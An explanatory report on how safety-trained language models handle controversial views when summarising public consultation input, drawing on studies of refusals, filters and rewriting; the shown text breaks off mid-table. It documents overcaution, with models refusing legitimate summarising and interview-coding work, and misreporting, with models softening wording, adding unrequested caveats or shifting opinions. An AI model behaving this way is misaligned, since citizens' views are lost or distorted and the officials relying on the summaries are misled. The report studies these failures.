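# How safety-trained language models soften or drop controversial views when they summarise public input

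## How models summarise public input, and what a faithful summary keeps

Public input is what citizens write or say to an institution that has asked for their views, such as responses to a town council's consultation, letters about a planned solar farm or comments on a government agency's proposed rule. Officials seldom read all of it themselves. For a long time staff and contractors sorted and summarised it, but many institutions now give part of that work to large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can label, group and summarise documents on request. The companies that build these models also train them to decline some requests and to avoid offensive or harmful output. Some people who respond to consultations sincerely hold views on immigration, religion or gender that others find offensive. Researchers have begun to ask whether models block, tone down,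 qualify or drop those views when they summarise, and whether this affects some political positions more than others.

### Why institutions use models for this

The pressure to summarise is clearest in American rulemaking. Before many federal rules take effect, the agency must publish a draft and let anyone comment on it, a procedure called notice and comment. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies issue more than 4,000 rules a year and that more than 40 agencies take comments through Regulations.gov. *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools* (CDO Council, 2021), from the federal government's council of chief data officers, refers to "millions of public comments" a year. A court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to answer a significant comment, so somebody has to find the significant ones.

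In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for comments on limits for PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water. By May it had received about 122,200, of which some 120,500 were mass mailings organised by campaign groups, according to *AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026) by the consultancy Cadmus. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a government research centre, estimates that manual review takes about five minutes per comment in its slides on its own tool, *CommentNEPA* (2025). At that rate, reviewing all the PFAS comments would take around 10,000 hours, and reviewing the 1,700 or so outside the mass mailings would take around 140. Most of the time saving therefore comes from recognising copies, which fairly simple software can do. A language model is more useful for the remaining comments, where people make their case in their own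 words.

Several federal tools do some of this work. Kim and colleagues list the Department of the Interior's Public Comment Analysis Tool (PCAT) among the earlier systems for classifying and organising comments. They also attribute Docketscope to the Department of Justice, and say it detects duplicate and computer-generated submissions, clusters comments by topic and identifies substantive arguments. Their source is a white paper by the company that sells Docketscope, so the description deserves some caution. PermitAI, which PNNL develops for the Department of Energy, supports environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and its component CommentNEPA handles the public's letters. The Department of Energy advertises efficiency gains of up to 50% for PermitAI as a whole.

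Newer uses involve more interpretation. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Canada's government used models to process the responses to its AI strategy consultation.

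Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that besides cutting costs, models could let thousands of people deliberate together, compared with 50 to 200 in a citizens' assembly. They concede, though, that the summaries models write often underrepresent minority views. In its memo *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen says it would prefer agencies not to use AI in rulemaking at all, but asks for disclosure and human verification where they do.

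### From the citizen's letter to the official's desk

Public input usually passes through five stages: collection, screening, labelling or clustering, summarising, and reporting to an official. A view can drop out or change at any stage.

Collecting public input is mostly clerical work. Staff download the submissions, convert them to one format and extract details such as the sender and date. They handle attachments, figures and tables separately. The AI company Imbue analysed about 1,200 individual comments to a US agency on AI accountability. Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that the model had trouble with comments that used graphics or a language other than English. If someone sends in a photographed placard, their view may be lost before anyone has considered it.

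At the screening stage, staff or software remove copies, irrelevant material and text that contains nothing an agency could act on. Kim and colleagues collected 9,438 comments from two environmental rulemakings for an experiment. Their filters removed 6,923 as near-duplicates and another 498 for having fewer than 50 words. The researchers chose these rules to build a sample. An agency would also need rules, though they might be different. The EPA has listed a tool, not yet in use, to identify "substantive material" in comments, according to the National Law Review. PNNL's working definition of a comment is narrower than the everyday one: a passage expressing a distinct idea, with "subject matter-specific context and requests" that an expert ought to check. Text that only expresses anger at a policy might not qualify.

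PNNL tested how well a model picks out the substantive comments in public letters. It gave CommentNEPA 250 letters about solar development on public land or the protection of migratory birds, and compared the sentences that the model marked as comments with those that experts had marked. Experts had also marked 78% of the model's selections (precision), but the model found only 20% of the experts' selections (recall), and a smaller share in longer documents. The test dates from April 2025 and left out the expert feedback that the tool normally learns from, so current performance may be much better. Safety training isn't needed to explain omissions from letters on these topics. Ordinary extraction can lose a great deal of relevant text, and any study of how models treat offensive views has to subtract that loss first.

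The tool then sorts the comments, either into categories that staff chose beforehand or by clustering, which means grouping similar texts and naming the groups afterwards. Either way, each category hides differences inside it. A label of "opposes" covers both a resident who thinks a rule is too strict and one who thinks it is far too lax. Imbue found that models gave more reliable answers to yes-or-no questions about each comment than to an open request for its concerns. Yes-or-no answers can also be counted. But this method finds only the opinions that staff thought to ask about, and they may not think of the ruder ones or may not want to write them down.

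Summarising often happens in layers. CommentNEPA first summarises each letter, then extracts concerns and supporting quotations, assigns them to topic bins, and finally summarises each bin with references to the original letters. At the early steps the model also criticises its own drafts, and the best version goes forward. Because the final text is a summary of extracts, wording that is softened early will probably stay soft. PNNL's slides include good and bad extracts. In a good one, a writer opposes the government's preferred plan because it would open 22 million acres of public land to solar development. A bad one reads: "The inclusion of future transmission lines in the plan is a concern." A reader cannot tell whether the writer wants the lines moved, buried, cancelled or merely studied. People suspect the same vagueness in summaries of views on immigration, but here it occurs on a less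 controversial subject.

Kim and colleagues tested summarising directly by attaching invented names and one of two occupations to 182 of their comments and asking eight commercial models to summarise each version. Models kept slightly less of the meaning when a comment came from a "street vendor" than when the same words came from a "financial analyst", a difference of roughly 1% on the study's similarity measure. Most changes were minor rephrasings, but in one extreme case a model summarised a comment in detail and then, when the same text came from the vendor, wrote that "No further substantive feedback was provided". The study is unusually relevant because it uses real public comments, but it varied who was speaking and not how offensive the view was. Its similarity measure could also miss softening. It captures whether two texts discuss the same topic, not whether one follows from the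 other, so a summary that stayed on topic but lost the commenter's actual demand could still score respectably.

The official gets a report of perhaps a few pages, with themes, some numbers and a handful of quotations. Good tools let the reader check the original comments. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI to try* (2025) describes how staff using CommentNEPA can see which comments its output draws on and make changes. That helps someone who already suspects a problem, but an official who reads a smooth paragraph has little reason to open the letters. Citizens often do not know that a model was involved. In October 2025 a legal group, Student Defense, announced a lawsuit to find out how far the Trump administration was using AI in rulemaking, after the Department of Education appeared to have used it on public comments.

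### What safety training does

A language model is first trained to predict text. The result is called a base model, and it will continue a bigoted rant about as readily as a recipe, because it has learned from both. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a format. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse some requests and avoid harmful or offensive output.

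Kim and colleagues name the usual methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the ones they preferred more likely. Another is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output so that the developer can correct it. Developers also fix some refusals in advance, under their own content policies. A content filter, by contrast, is a separate classifier that blocks text before it reaches the model or after the model has produced it, so it can remove a comment that the model would otherwise have summarised.

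A model can summarise controversial views faithfully if it learns the difference between reporting a view and endorsing it. Someone who writes that twelve respondents said "Immigrants are ruining this town" vouches only for what the respondents said, and would be reporting falsely if they made it milder. Court reporters routinely record statements without endorsing them. A slur can still hurt when quoted, which is a reason to avoid repeating particular words but not to change the views that respondents expressed.

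Training may do a poor job of teaching models the difference between endorsing an opinion and reporting it. People rate particular pieces of text, and an endorsement and a report of the same opinion share most of their words. If raters mainly saw a hostile sentence about a religion in answers that asserted it, and marked those answers down, the model might learn to avoid the sentence everywhere, even in an accurate report. Developers can write an exception for reporting into their guidelines, but the model still has to learn it from training, and only testing can show how often it fails to. Kim and colleagues found an effect of occupation but none of gender. They suggest post-training as one possible reason, since developers have worked harder on gender bias, but they say their experiment cannot settle the question.

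### Five things a summary can keep or lose

Every summary leaves out words, so the survival of the citizen's wording is a poor test of faithfulness. An official who has to act on a comment needs five things from it:

- the claim, meaning what the citizen asserts or demands, including their stance for or against;
- the target, meaning the person, group, institution or practice that the claim is about;
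- the reason the citizen gives;
- the intensity with which they put it;
- the number of people who hold the view.

A summary can lose one part of a view and keep the rest. "Residents oppose the bypass" gives a claim and a target but no reason. "Many residents are furious about the bypass" adds intensity and a rough number, but leaves unclear whether they are furious that the council is building it or that the council hasn't built it yet.

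Numbers can be misread even when no model is involved. According to *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, a post about a proposed rule from the White House budget office, the comment count on Regulations.gov is not the number of comments people submitted, though journalists reasonably took it to be. Imbue's report is clearer because it gives proportions. Three quarters of its commenters called for AI regulation, and 9% described a harm they had suffered themselves. If Imbue had written "some" for both, readers would not have known that the first group was much larger.

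How much each of the five matters depends on why the institution asked for comments. Kim and colleagues stress that in American rulemaking the quality of arguments and the range of perspectives count for more than the number of comments. An agency seeking technical information can do without knowing how angry a commenter is. But in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*, Livermore, Eidelman and Grom point out that public comment also gathers political information and gives people a chance to express themselves and to feel fairly treated. For those purposes, how strongly people feel and how many share a view are a large part of what they want to convey. A council that asks residents what they think of a local plan usually wants to know both.

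A summary can often omit insults and slurs without losing any of the five. If a resident writes, "You morons, the new crossing is forty metres from a blind bend," the summary can leave out "you morons", record a strong objection and give the blind bend as the reason. But sometimes the insult contains the claim. "The planning officer is a crook" is an allegation of corruption, which is lost if "crook" is removed. A resident who writes "They're parasites" is claiming that a group takes from the town and gives nothing back. A slur may also be the only word that identifies the target. In that case the summary can use the group's ordinary name and mention that the writer used a slur, which records the contempt without repeating the word.

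### One comment, four summaries

Suppose a council asks residents about a plan to house asylum seekers in a local hotel, and six hundred people reply. One writes, "Stop bringing in people whose religion treats women as property." Thirty-nine others make the same point in much the same tone. This example is invented, as are the four summaries below.

| Version | What the official reads | What it loses |
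|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Forty of the 600 respondents demanded that the town stop taking in people whose religion, they said, treats women as property. | None of the five |
| Softened | Some residents raised concerns about cultural integration. | Claim, target, reason and intensity; the number shrinks to "some" |
| Caveated | The faithful sentence, followed by: "However, this is a generalisation, and attitudes to women vary widely within every religion." | None of the five outright, but the rebuttal weakens the intensity and comes from no respondent |
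| Omitted | Respondents raised parking, pressure on the local surgery and the loss of the hotel's wedding trade. | All five |

The faithful version reports the view of the forty without endorsing it. "They said" attributes the charge against the religion to the people who made it, and "demanded" conveys the bluntness of the command. The comment names no religion, so writing "Muslims" would be a guess, however likely, at a target the writer left implicit. It is also unclear whether the writer means everyone the hotel would house or only those of a certain faith, and the faithful sentence keeps that ambiguity.

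The softened sentence is the more interesting failure because it looks acceptable, being courteous and roughly on topic. But an official who reads it might reasonably respond with language classes and a welcome evening, which would not answer people who want the arrivals to stop. The sentence would equally fit a resident who supports the plan and fears that locals will be hostile to the newcomers, so the summary merges two opposite views. It also leaves out women, although their treatment was the only reason given.

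The problem with the caveat is that the model added it. The rebuttal may well be true, but the council asked what residents think, and a reader could easily mistake the "However" for the opinion of other respondents. This version would pass a check that covers only the five elements, so the check also needs to confirm that a resident wrote each point. An official may want context on a factual claim, and could add it in a separate note under their own name to keep it apart from the residents' answers.

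An omitted theme leaves no trace in the summary, whereas a suspicious reader can at least click on "cultural integration" where the tool allows it. Omission is also the failure with the most innocent explanations. The comment might have gone into a category called "other", or the model might have missed it, as CommentNEPA missed most of what the experts marked. The comment is also only ten words long, so the 50-word minimum that Kim and colleagues applied would have excluded it before any model summarised it.

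## Comments that a model refuses or a filter blocks

A comment that passes screening can still be lost when a model is asked to summarise it. The model may refuse and write an apology instead of a summary, or a content filter may block the text. Either way, the citizen's comment doesn't reach the official. Staff who want to recover it need to know which happened, because they can sometimes adjust a filter but can do much less about a refusal.

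### How refusals and filters show up

A model's refusal is ordinary text, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A refusal may also be partial, where the model does the task but adds a disclaimer, or covers most of a letter but declines one passage. A filter scores text for categories such as hate or violence, and when a score passes a threshold, the software that sent the comment receives an error code instead of text.

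The more accurately a summary reports a hateful comment, the more it resembles the text that a filter on the model's output is meant to block. A vaguer summary, such as "Some residents raised concerns about cultural integration", would pass the filter.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models only to repeat texts about social issues, and counted every failure as a refusal. To find refusals in DeepSeek's Chinese answers, the researchers searched for polite phrases and the codes "content_filter" and "Content Exists Risk". Staff who search their logs only for apologies would miss comments that a filter blocked. The researchers also found that models often decline because a text is too long, so a letter may be missing from a summary because of its length rather than its opinions.

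Some operators can turn a filter down or off, but this does not undo what the model learned in safety training. Google's filters for its Gemini models rate how likely text is to be unsafe, from negligible to high, and developers choose the level at which blocking begins. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write abusive text about various groups, first with every filter off and then with the filters blocking only text rated high. In both settings the model refused requests about Ethiopians, Turks and Indians especially often.

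The probability that a comment is abusive is also different from the severity of the abuse. A filter may assign a higher probability to a four-word insult than to a page of carefully worded contempt, in which case a strict setting would mostly block rude comments.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the model refused a comment or a filter blocked it. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers can add instructions, classifiers and filters after training a model, and that they disclose only part of this. The people who run a consultation tool are better placed to tell, since they can read the error codes.

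What happens to a comment after a refusal or a block depends on the program around the model. The program should try again and, if that fails, pass the comment to a member of staff, but it may instead skip the comment or save the refusal message as if it were the summary. Worse, if a tool that labels comments as supporting, opposing or neutral uses "neutral" as the default when it gets no usable label, it would record some of a rule's angriest opponents as having no opinion. The UK government has made ThemeFinder, its tool for finding themes in consultation responses, open source, so outsiders can look up in the code how it handles a response that the model won't process. With a commercial product, the institution has to ask the vendor.

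### What developers tell their models to do

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends partly on what the developer intended. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, contains an exception that closely fits public input (OpenAI, 2025). Under this exception, models should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify user-supplied text, even where they would normally have to withhold such output. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little ability to do harm from a summary of it. OpenAI also mentions content moderation and annotation as legitimate work that requires models to handle unpleasant material.

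A separate rule in the same edition forbids hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and dehumanising language. But it allows models to describe such content objectively in critical, analytical or educational contexts if they do not endorse it. Summarising a consultation is surely analytical. One of OpenAI's examples of a request to refuse is "List all the reasons the Christians should be put into camps." If a resident sent such a list to the council and the council asked for a summary, the model would be reporting a demand that somebody had made, and a refusal would be an error by OpenAI's own standard. The same goes for the invented comment about a religion that treats women as property.

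The exception covers only what is in the user's text. The model may not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts, which on the whole helps accuracy, and it may not follow links or titles to fetch disallowed content. A tool that pastes each comment into its request is covered, but an AI agent that gets a web address and collects the comments itself seems to fall outside the exception, although the institution wants the same thing in both cases. OpenAI also reserves the right to take further system-level precautions, so a filter might still block comments that the model is allowed to summarise.

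Another of OpenAI's examples makes the boundary less clear. A user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves of an answer that labels the quotation as propaganda and criticises it, but treats an answer that gives only the quotation and its historical source as a violation. The model supplies the quotation in that example, whereas in a consultation the resident supplies the text and nobody has asked for criticism, so the exception for supplied text ought to apply. A model trained on both kinds of case could easily confuse them.

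OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority among instructions fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice, but an operator who relies on the exception for supplied text should still check its wording in the current edition. An earlier update, dated to August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is useful for answering questions, but a consultation tool should not apply it to residents' premises, since its job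 is to report them.

Models do not always follow their developers' published rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It is harder to call a particular refusal by one of Anthropic's Claude models a breach of the rules because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution, puts more weight on character and virtue than on rules of action.

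*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal as declining a legitimate task because the supplied text is sensitive. One of its examples is a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The task is harmless regardless of the sentence's content, and some agencies use models for this kind of analysis.

Operators can try to prevent such errors in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any comment. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes several wordings for this. One is an instruction to treat quoted text "as content to process, not as commands". Another adds that if the task would add harmful detail, the model should keep its answer "high-level" or decline that part. A high-level answer is sensible for a text about explosives, but asking for one on a resident's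 comment about immigrants is close to asking the model to write "concerns about cultural integration".

According to the paper, system prompts have more effect on how readily a model refuses than on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator who asks for fewer refusals should therefore expect fewer justified refusals as well as fewer mistaken ones. That is probably acceptable for an internal summarising tool, which the public cannot ask to write anything, as long as the model also ignores instructions that people hide in their comments.

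### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

The most direct evidence that refusals can remove sincere testimony comes from public health research. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used models to code interviews by labelling passages with their themes, much as a consultation tool assigns topics to letters. The interviewees were 21 Black men from the Washington, DC area who had gone to a trauma centre with violent injuries. A researcher interviewed each of them for about an hour between 2013 and 2015.

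The team used two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. The researchers usually split the transcripts into pieces of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and asked the model to list the themes in each piece. Many of the prompts told the model that it was an anthropologist trying to understand survivors' experiences. Over 118 runs, the researchers varied the wording of the prompts and how they split the transcripts.

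The models refused 44% of the requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the rate depended heavily on the set-up. The process left out up to 65% of what some of the men had said. The models most often cited the violence as the reason for refusing. They declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", and in some cases "to sexualize or objectify survivors of firearm violence", although nobody had asked them to do either. They also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, two subjects the original interviews were meant to explore.

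The men spoke African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and some used the n-word in its reclaimed sense, without contempt. Zhu and colleagues report that explicit language and African American English, especially the n-word, almost guaranteed a refusal. The human coders, who were Black women, had no such difficulty with the same transcripts. The models ran on the university's own servers, so a cloud provider's filter probably didn't cause the losses.

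The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of dialect. It had no standard English version of each passage, and a passage containing slang might also describe a shooting. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a study on countering hate speech, supports the idea that single words can trigger refusals. The researchers asked models to write replies to hateful posts, and a model from Cohere was particularly sensitive to explicit insults for women. If refusals generally work this way, they depend on vocabulary as well as opinion. A resident describing racist abuse shouted at her outside a mosque might have to repeat the slurs, and her comment could be refused as a result, while a polite letter calling for the mosque's closure is accepted.

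The interview study also found that the share of refusals in a run had almost no correlation with how many main themes the run recovered. The best runs recovered all 11 that the human coders had identified. The models produced about 3,000 different labels per run on average, and a theme counted as found if a single label matched it. A list of themes can therefore look complete to someone checking a summary, even when the model has refused nearly half of the text. Such a list would badly mislead a council that wants to know how many residents hold a view.

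The 44% figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary consultations, because the transcripts were unusually graphic and both models were small and came from the same developer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on political survey questions. It refused more often than any other model whose refusal rate they compared, and five models from other developers refused less than 1% of the same questions. A council could probably avoid many refusals by choosing a different model.

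### Who gets refused more often

If models refused all opinions equally often, an institution would lose detail but still see the same balance of views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues provide the best current data on whether they do. They wrote 2,700 short biographies of imaginary users, varying their politics, race, gender, age and education. They gave the models each biography with questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, and the models had to answer on a five-point scale. The table gives the share of questions that the models refused at the first attempt, and covers the five models that refused at least 1% overall.

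| Model | Overall | Conservative user | Liberal user | Politically neutral user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 29.7% | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 17.9% | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 7.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 5.4% | Gap below 5 points | Gap below 5 points | Gap below 5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 2.4% | Gap below 5 points | Gap below 5 points | Gap below 5 points |

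Three of the models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones, and in the two Llama models the difference appeared on every topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, so either political label made a refusal more likely. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so it was mainly the liberal label that changed its refusal rate.

Refusal rates also varied by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 4.5% of those about Gaza, while Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about Gaza most, at 59%. A council that tests its tool only on comments about parking will therefore learn little about how it handles comments about abortion. The user's race also affected refusals, but not in the same way for every model. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most, while the other two models with a political gap refused White users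 most.

Gemini showed no clear gap, but even after repeated attempts it gave a usable rating to only 59% of the prompts with biographies. It failed more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%), mostly by giving a general overview of the issue with no rating. Such an overview doesn't look like a refusal, so if a consultation tool gave one in place of a person's opinion, it would be harder to spot than an apology.

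Repeating a refused request sometimes produces an answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 30% of questions the first time, but gave usable answers to 83% after retries. A program that gives up at the first refusal therefore loses comments that the same model might have processed on a retry.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which imaginary users revealed their politics in small talk and then pressed for an opinion. On abortion, Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else, which reverses the gap in the table. OpenAI's GPT answered everyone, and Google's Gemma refused everyone, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B refused less than 1% of their survey questions. The results differ partly because Timoneda counts an answer without a position as a refusal. The studies also used different model versions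 and styles of conversation. No developer's models seem to have a fixed rate of political refusal that an institution could apply to its own task.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, includes two examples of older models refusing requests that most people would call liberal. Meta's Llama 2 would not draft a tweet in favour of legal abortion, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku would not write an email encouraging atheism, because it might be propaganda. Llama 2 said it could not write something that "promotes or glorifies abortion", and the later Llama models used the same verbs about violence when they refused the survivors' interviews. It looks like a stock phrase that the models use whenever a subject is sensitive. Two examples are too few to estimate rates, but they are a reason to doubt that the refused requests have always been conservative ones.

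Whether a model refuses can depend more on the group a text is about than on the writer's politics. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 requests for harmful text, such as a blog post calling some group unworthy of education, and made a version of each for 41 groups. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which the model wrote the text but added a disclaimer.

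Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists, with atheists and Christians also near the bottom. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. Gemini and Llama refused more often for transgender people than for men or women. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender, but every other combination of model and characteristic did show a significant difference. When the researchers combined a group that had a high refusal rate with one that had a low rate, the combined group usually got nearly as many refusals as the high-rate group alone.

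The models were supposed to refuse these requests, which were for abuse, but Khorramrouz and Levy object that they protected some groups less than others. If the same pattern carries over to summaries, hostile comments about Muslims would disappear more often than equally hostile comments about Christians. In an immigration consultation, hostility to Muslims or Mexicans probably comes mostly from people who want less immigration. Their side would lose more comments, even if the model had no rule about immigration policy and did not favour either party.

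It is far from certain that these habits carry over to summaries. The persona experiment used survey questions and the experiment on target groups used requests for abusive text, so neither tested summarising. A model may decline to give its own rating on abortion because its developer wants it to stay neutral, but that would be no reason to decline to report a resident's view. The biographies also described the user, who in a consultation is the council rather than the commenter. When Kim and colleagues attached different occupations to real public comments, the summaries changed by only about 1%, which suggests that the author's identity has a smaller effect when a model summarises. That result doesn't show whether left- and right-leaning views fare differently in summaries, which needs separate evidence.

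### How unequal refusals change the totals

Even modest differences in refusal rates can change what an official concludes. In a hypothetical consultation on immigration, 300 of 1,000 comments call for tighter restrictions. The model refuses 20% of those 300 comments and 2% of the other 700, so it processes 240 restrictive comments and 686 others. The restrictive share falls from 30% to 25.9% (240/926).

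In general, let *s* be the true share of a view, *r* the rate at which the model refuses comments that express it, and *q* the refusal rate for all other comments. The share that the official sees is

*s*′ = *s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)].

If *r* and *q* are equal, they cancel out and the share stays the same. A model that refused 44% of all comments at random would leave out 440 people out of 1,000 and still give the right percentages, apart from random variation. If *r* is larger than *q*, the view's share falls, which can turn a narrow majority into a minority. A view that 52% of respondents hold drops to 49.4% if the model refuses 10% of the comments that express it and none of the others.

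The ratio between two refusal rates can mislead as a measure of how much refusals skew a set of comments. Llama 4 Scout refused conservative users 4.4 times as often as liberal ones, and Llama 3.1 8B only 1.6 times as often. As an illustration, if the same rates applied to comments from equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, the conservative share would fall from 50% to 47.2% with Llama 4 Scout, but to 45.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. The share depends on how many of each group's comments survive, and Llama 3.1 8B refuses so much more often that it lowers the conservative share further despite its smaller ratio.

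The formula treats each comment as a separate request. Many more comments are lost if the software puts 20 in each request and a single offending comment makes the model refuse all of them. With the rates from the immigration example, random grouping and no second attempt, only about 215 of the 1,000 comments would get through. The restrictive share among them would still be about 25.9%, because the other comments in a refused request are lost regardless of the opinions they express.

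Sorting the comments by opinion first would change that. The 300 restrictive comments would fill 15 requests, each with about a 1% chance of containing no comment that the model refuses. On average, only three or four of the 300 would be summarised, compared with about 467 of the other 700, and the restrictive share would fall below 1%. This is a worst case. It assumes that refusals are independent, and a real model might skip the offending comment and summarise the rest. But tools such as CommentNEPA group material by topic before they write the final summary, so a refusal at that step could remove a whole theme. In the interview study, Zhu and colleagues saw refusals at a similar point, when they asked the models to name clusters of themes.

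## Milder wording and added caveats

Most controversial texts do not trigger a refusal. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to rewrite tweets on contested subjects, some of them hateful or offensive, and eight of the nine refused fewer than 2%. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 30% of the survey questions in the persona experiment but only 0.6% of the tweets. In a consultation, comments like these would reach the summary, but the summary might misstate the resident's opinion.

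### How the wording changes

Suppose a resident writes to the council: "The imam lied to us about the loudspeaker, and I'm sick of being woken at five." A model can soften this comment without dropping it. It can replace a specific term with a general one, so that the imam's loudspeaker becomes "noise from places of worship". It can turn the accusation of lying into a feeling, such as "concerns about communication". It can leave out how fed up the resident is. Or it can add that many people value the call to prayer, which may be true, but the resident didn't say it.

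Some generalising is unavoidable. If thirty people complain about the loudspeaker and each mentions a different hour, the summary needs a phrase like "early in the morning" to cover them all. But a general phrase misleads when it also covers things nobody complained about. "Noise from places of worship" includes church bells, so an official who read it might reasonably contact a church about its bells.

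Legal caution can produce the same vagueness. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a model that would not repeat the Wikipedia page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault. The model said the allegations could be defamatory and offered a "neutral overview" instead, without explaining why the page was not neutral. A council may have good reasons to keep the imam's name out of a published report, but the official who handles complaints still needs to know that a resident accused someone of lying.

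### Posts that models rewrote

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied AI help with writing on social media, such as the button that LinkedIn used to offer for improving a post. Each model worked from a human text and was instructed to keep its meaning, so any change of opinion came from the model. The human texts covered 13 topics. Some were old tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The others were single sentences from the internet that argued for or against abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, legal marijuana, the minimum wage, nuclear energy or school uniforms.

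The researchers asked nine models to improve the tweets and turn the sentences into posts. One, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was proprietary. The other eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They gave each model a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request in three ways (for example, asking for a more polished or more engaging version) and collected several answers to each.

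To score the opinions, the team used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each topic, they computed one average embedding for human texts in favour and another for human texts against. They then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its relative closeness to the two averages, and combined five such classifiers. Together, these classified about 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the sentences correctly.

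The shift is *y* − *x*, where *x* is the score of the human text and *y* is the score of the model's version. If a tweet in favour of feminism goes from 0.70 to 0.96, the shift is +0.26 and the tweet has become stronger. A tweet against feminism that goes from 0.10 to 0.36 has the same shift but has become weaker. A model that only toned tweets down would push both towards 0.5, so the two shifts would have opposite signs.

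The shifts were usually towards one side of a topic. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved tweets towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Clinton and Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Other models and the sentence-based task gave broadly similar results, although the average shift was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The shift in favour of both Clinton and Trump suggests that part of the effect is a general tendency to produce positive statements about any topic.

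The models made some opinions stronger. One person had written that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration by a "vocal advocate for equality", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. A remark that liberals disliked Trump's rise in the polls became praise for his "shared dreams, values, and victory", and its score rose from 0.71 to 0.98. In the atheism example, the rewrite strengthened opposition instead of support. Someone nervous about becoming a vicar ended up "half-convinced it's my destiny", and the score fell from 0.23 to 0.06. In a consultation, changes like these would make mild supporters of a plan sound like campaigners, which would mislead an official comparing the two sides even if the summary reported every opponent accurately.

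These average shifts exclude posts that switched sides when rewritten, because Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that users would not publish a post that contradicted their own view. They counted these reversals separately. The table gives the share of texts that the classifiers placed on the opposite side after rewriting, for two of the nine models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
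|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
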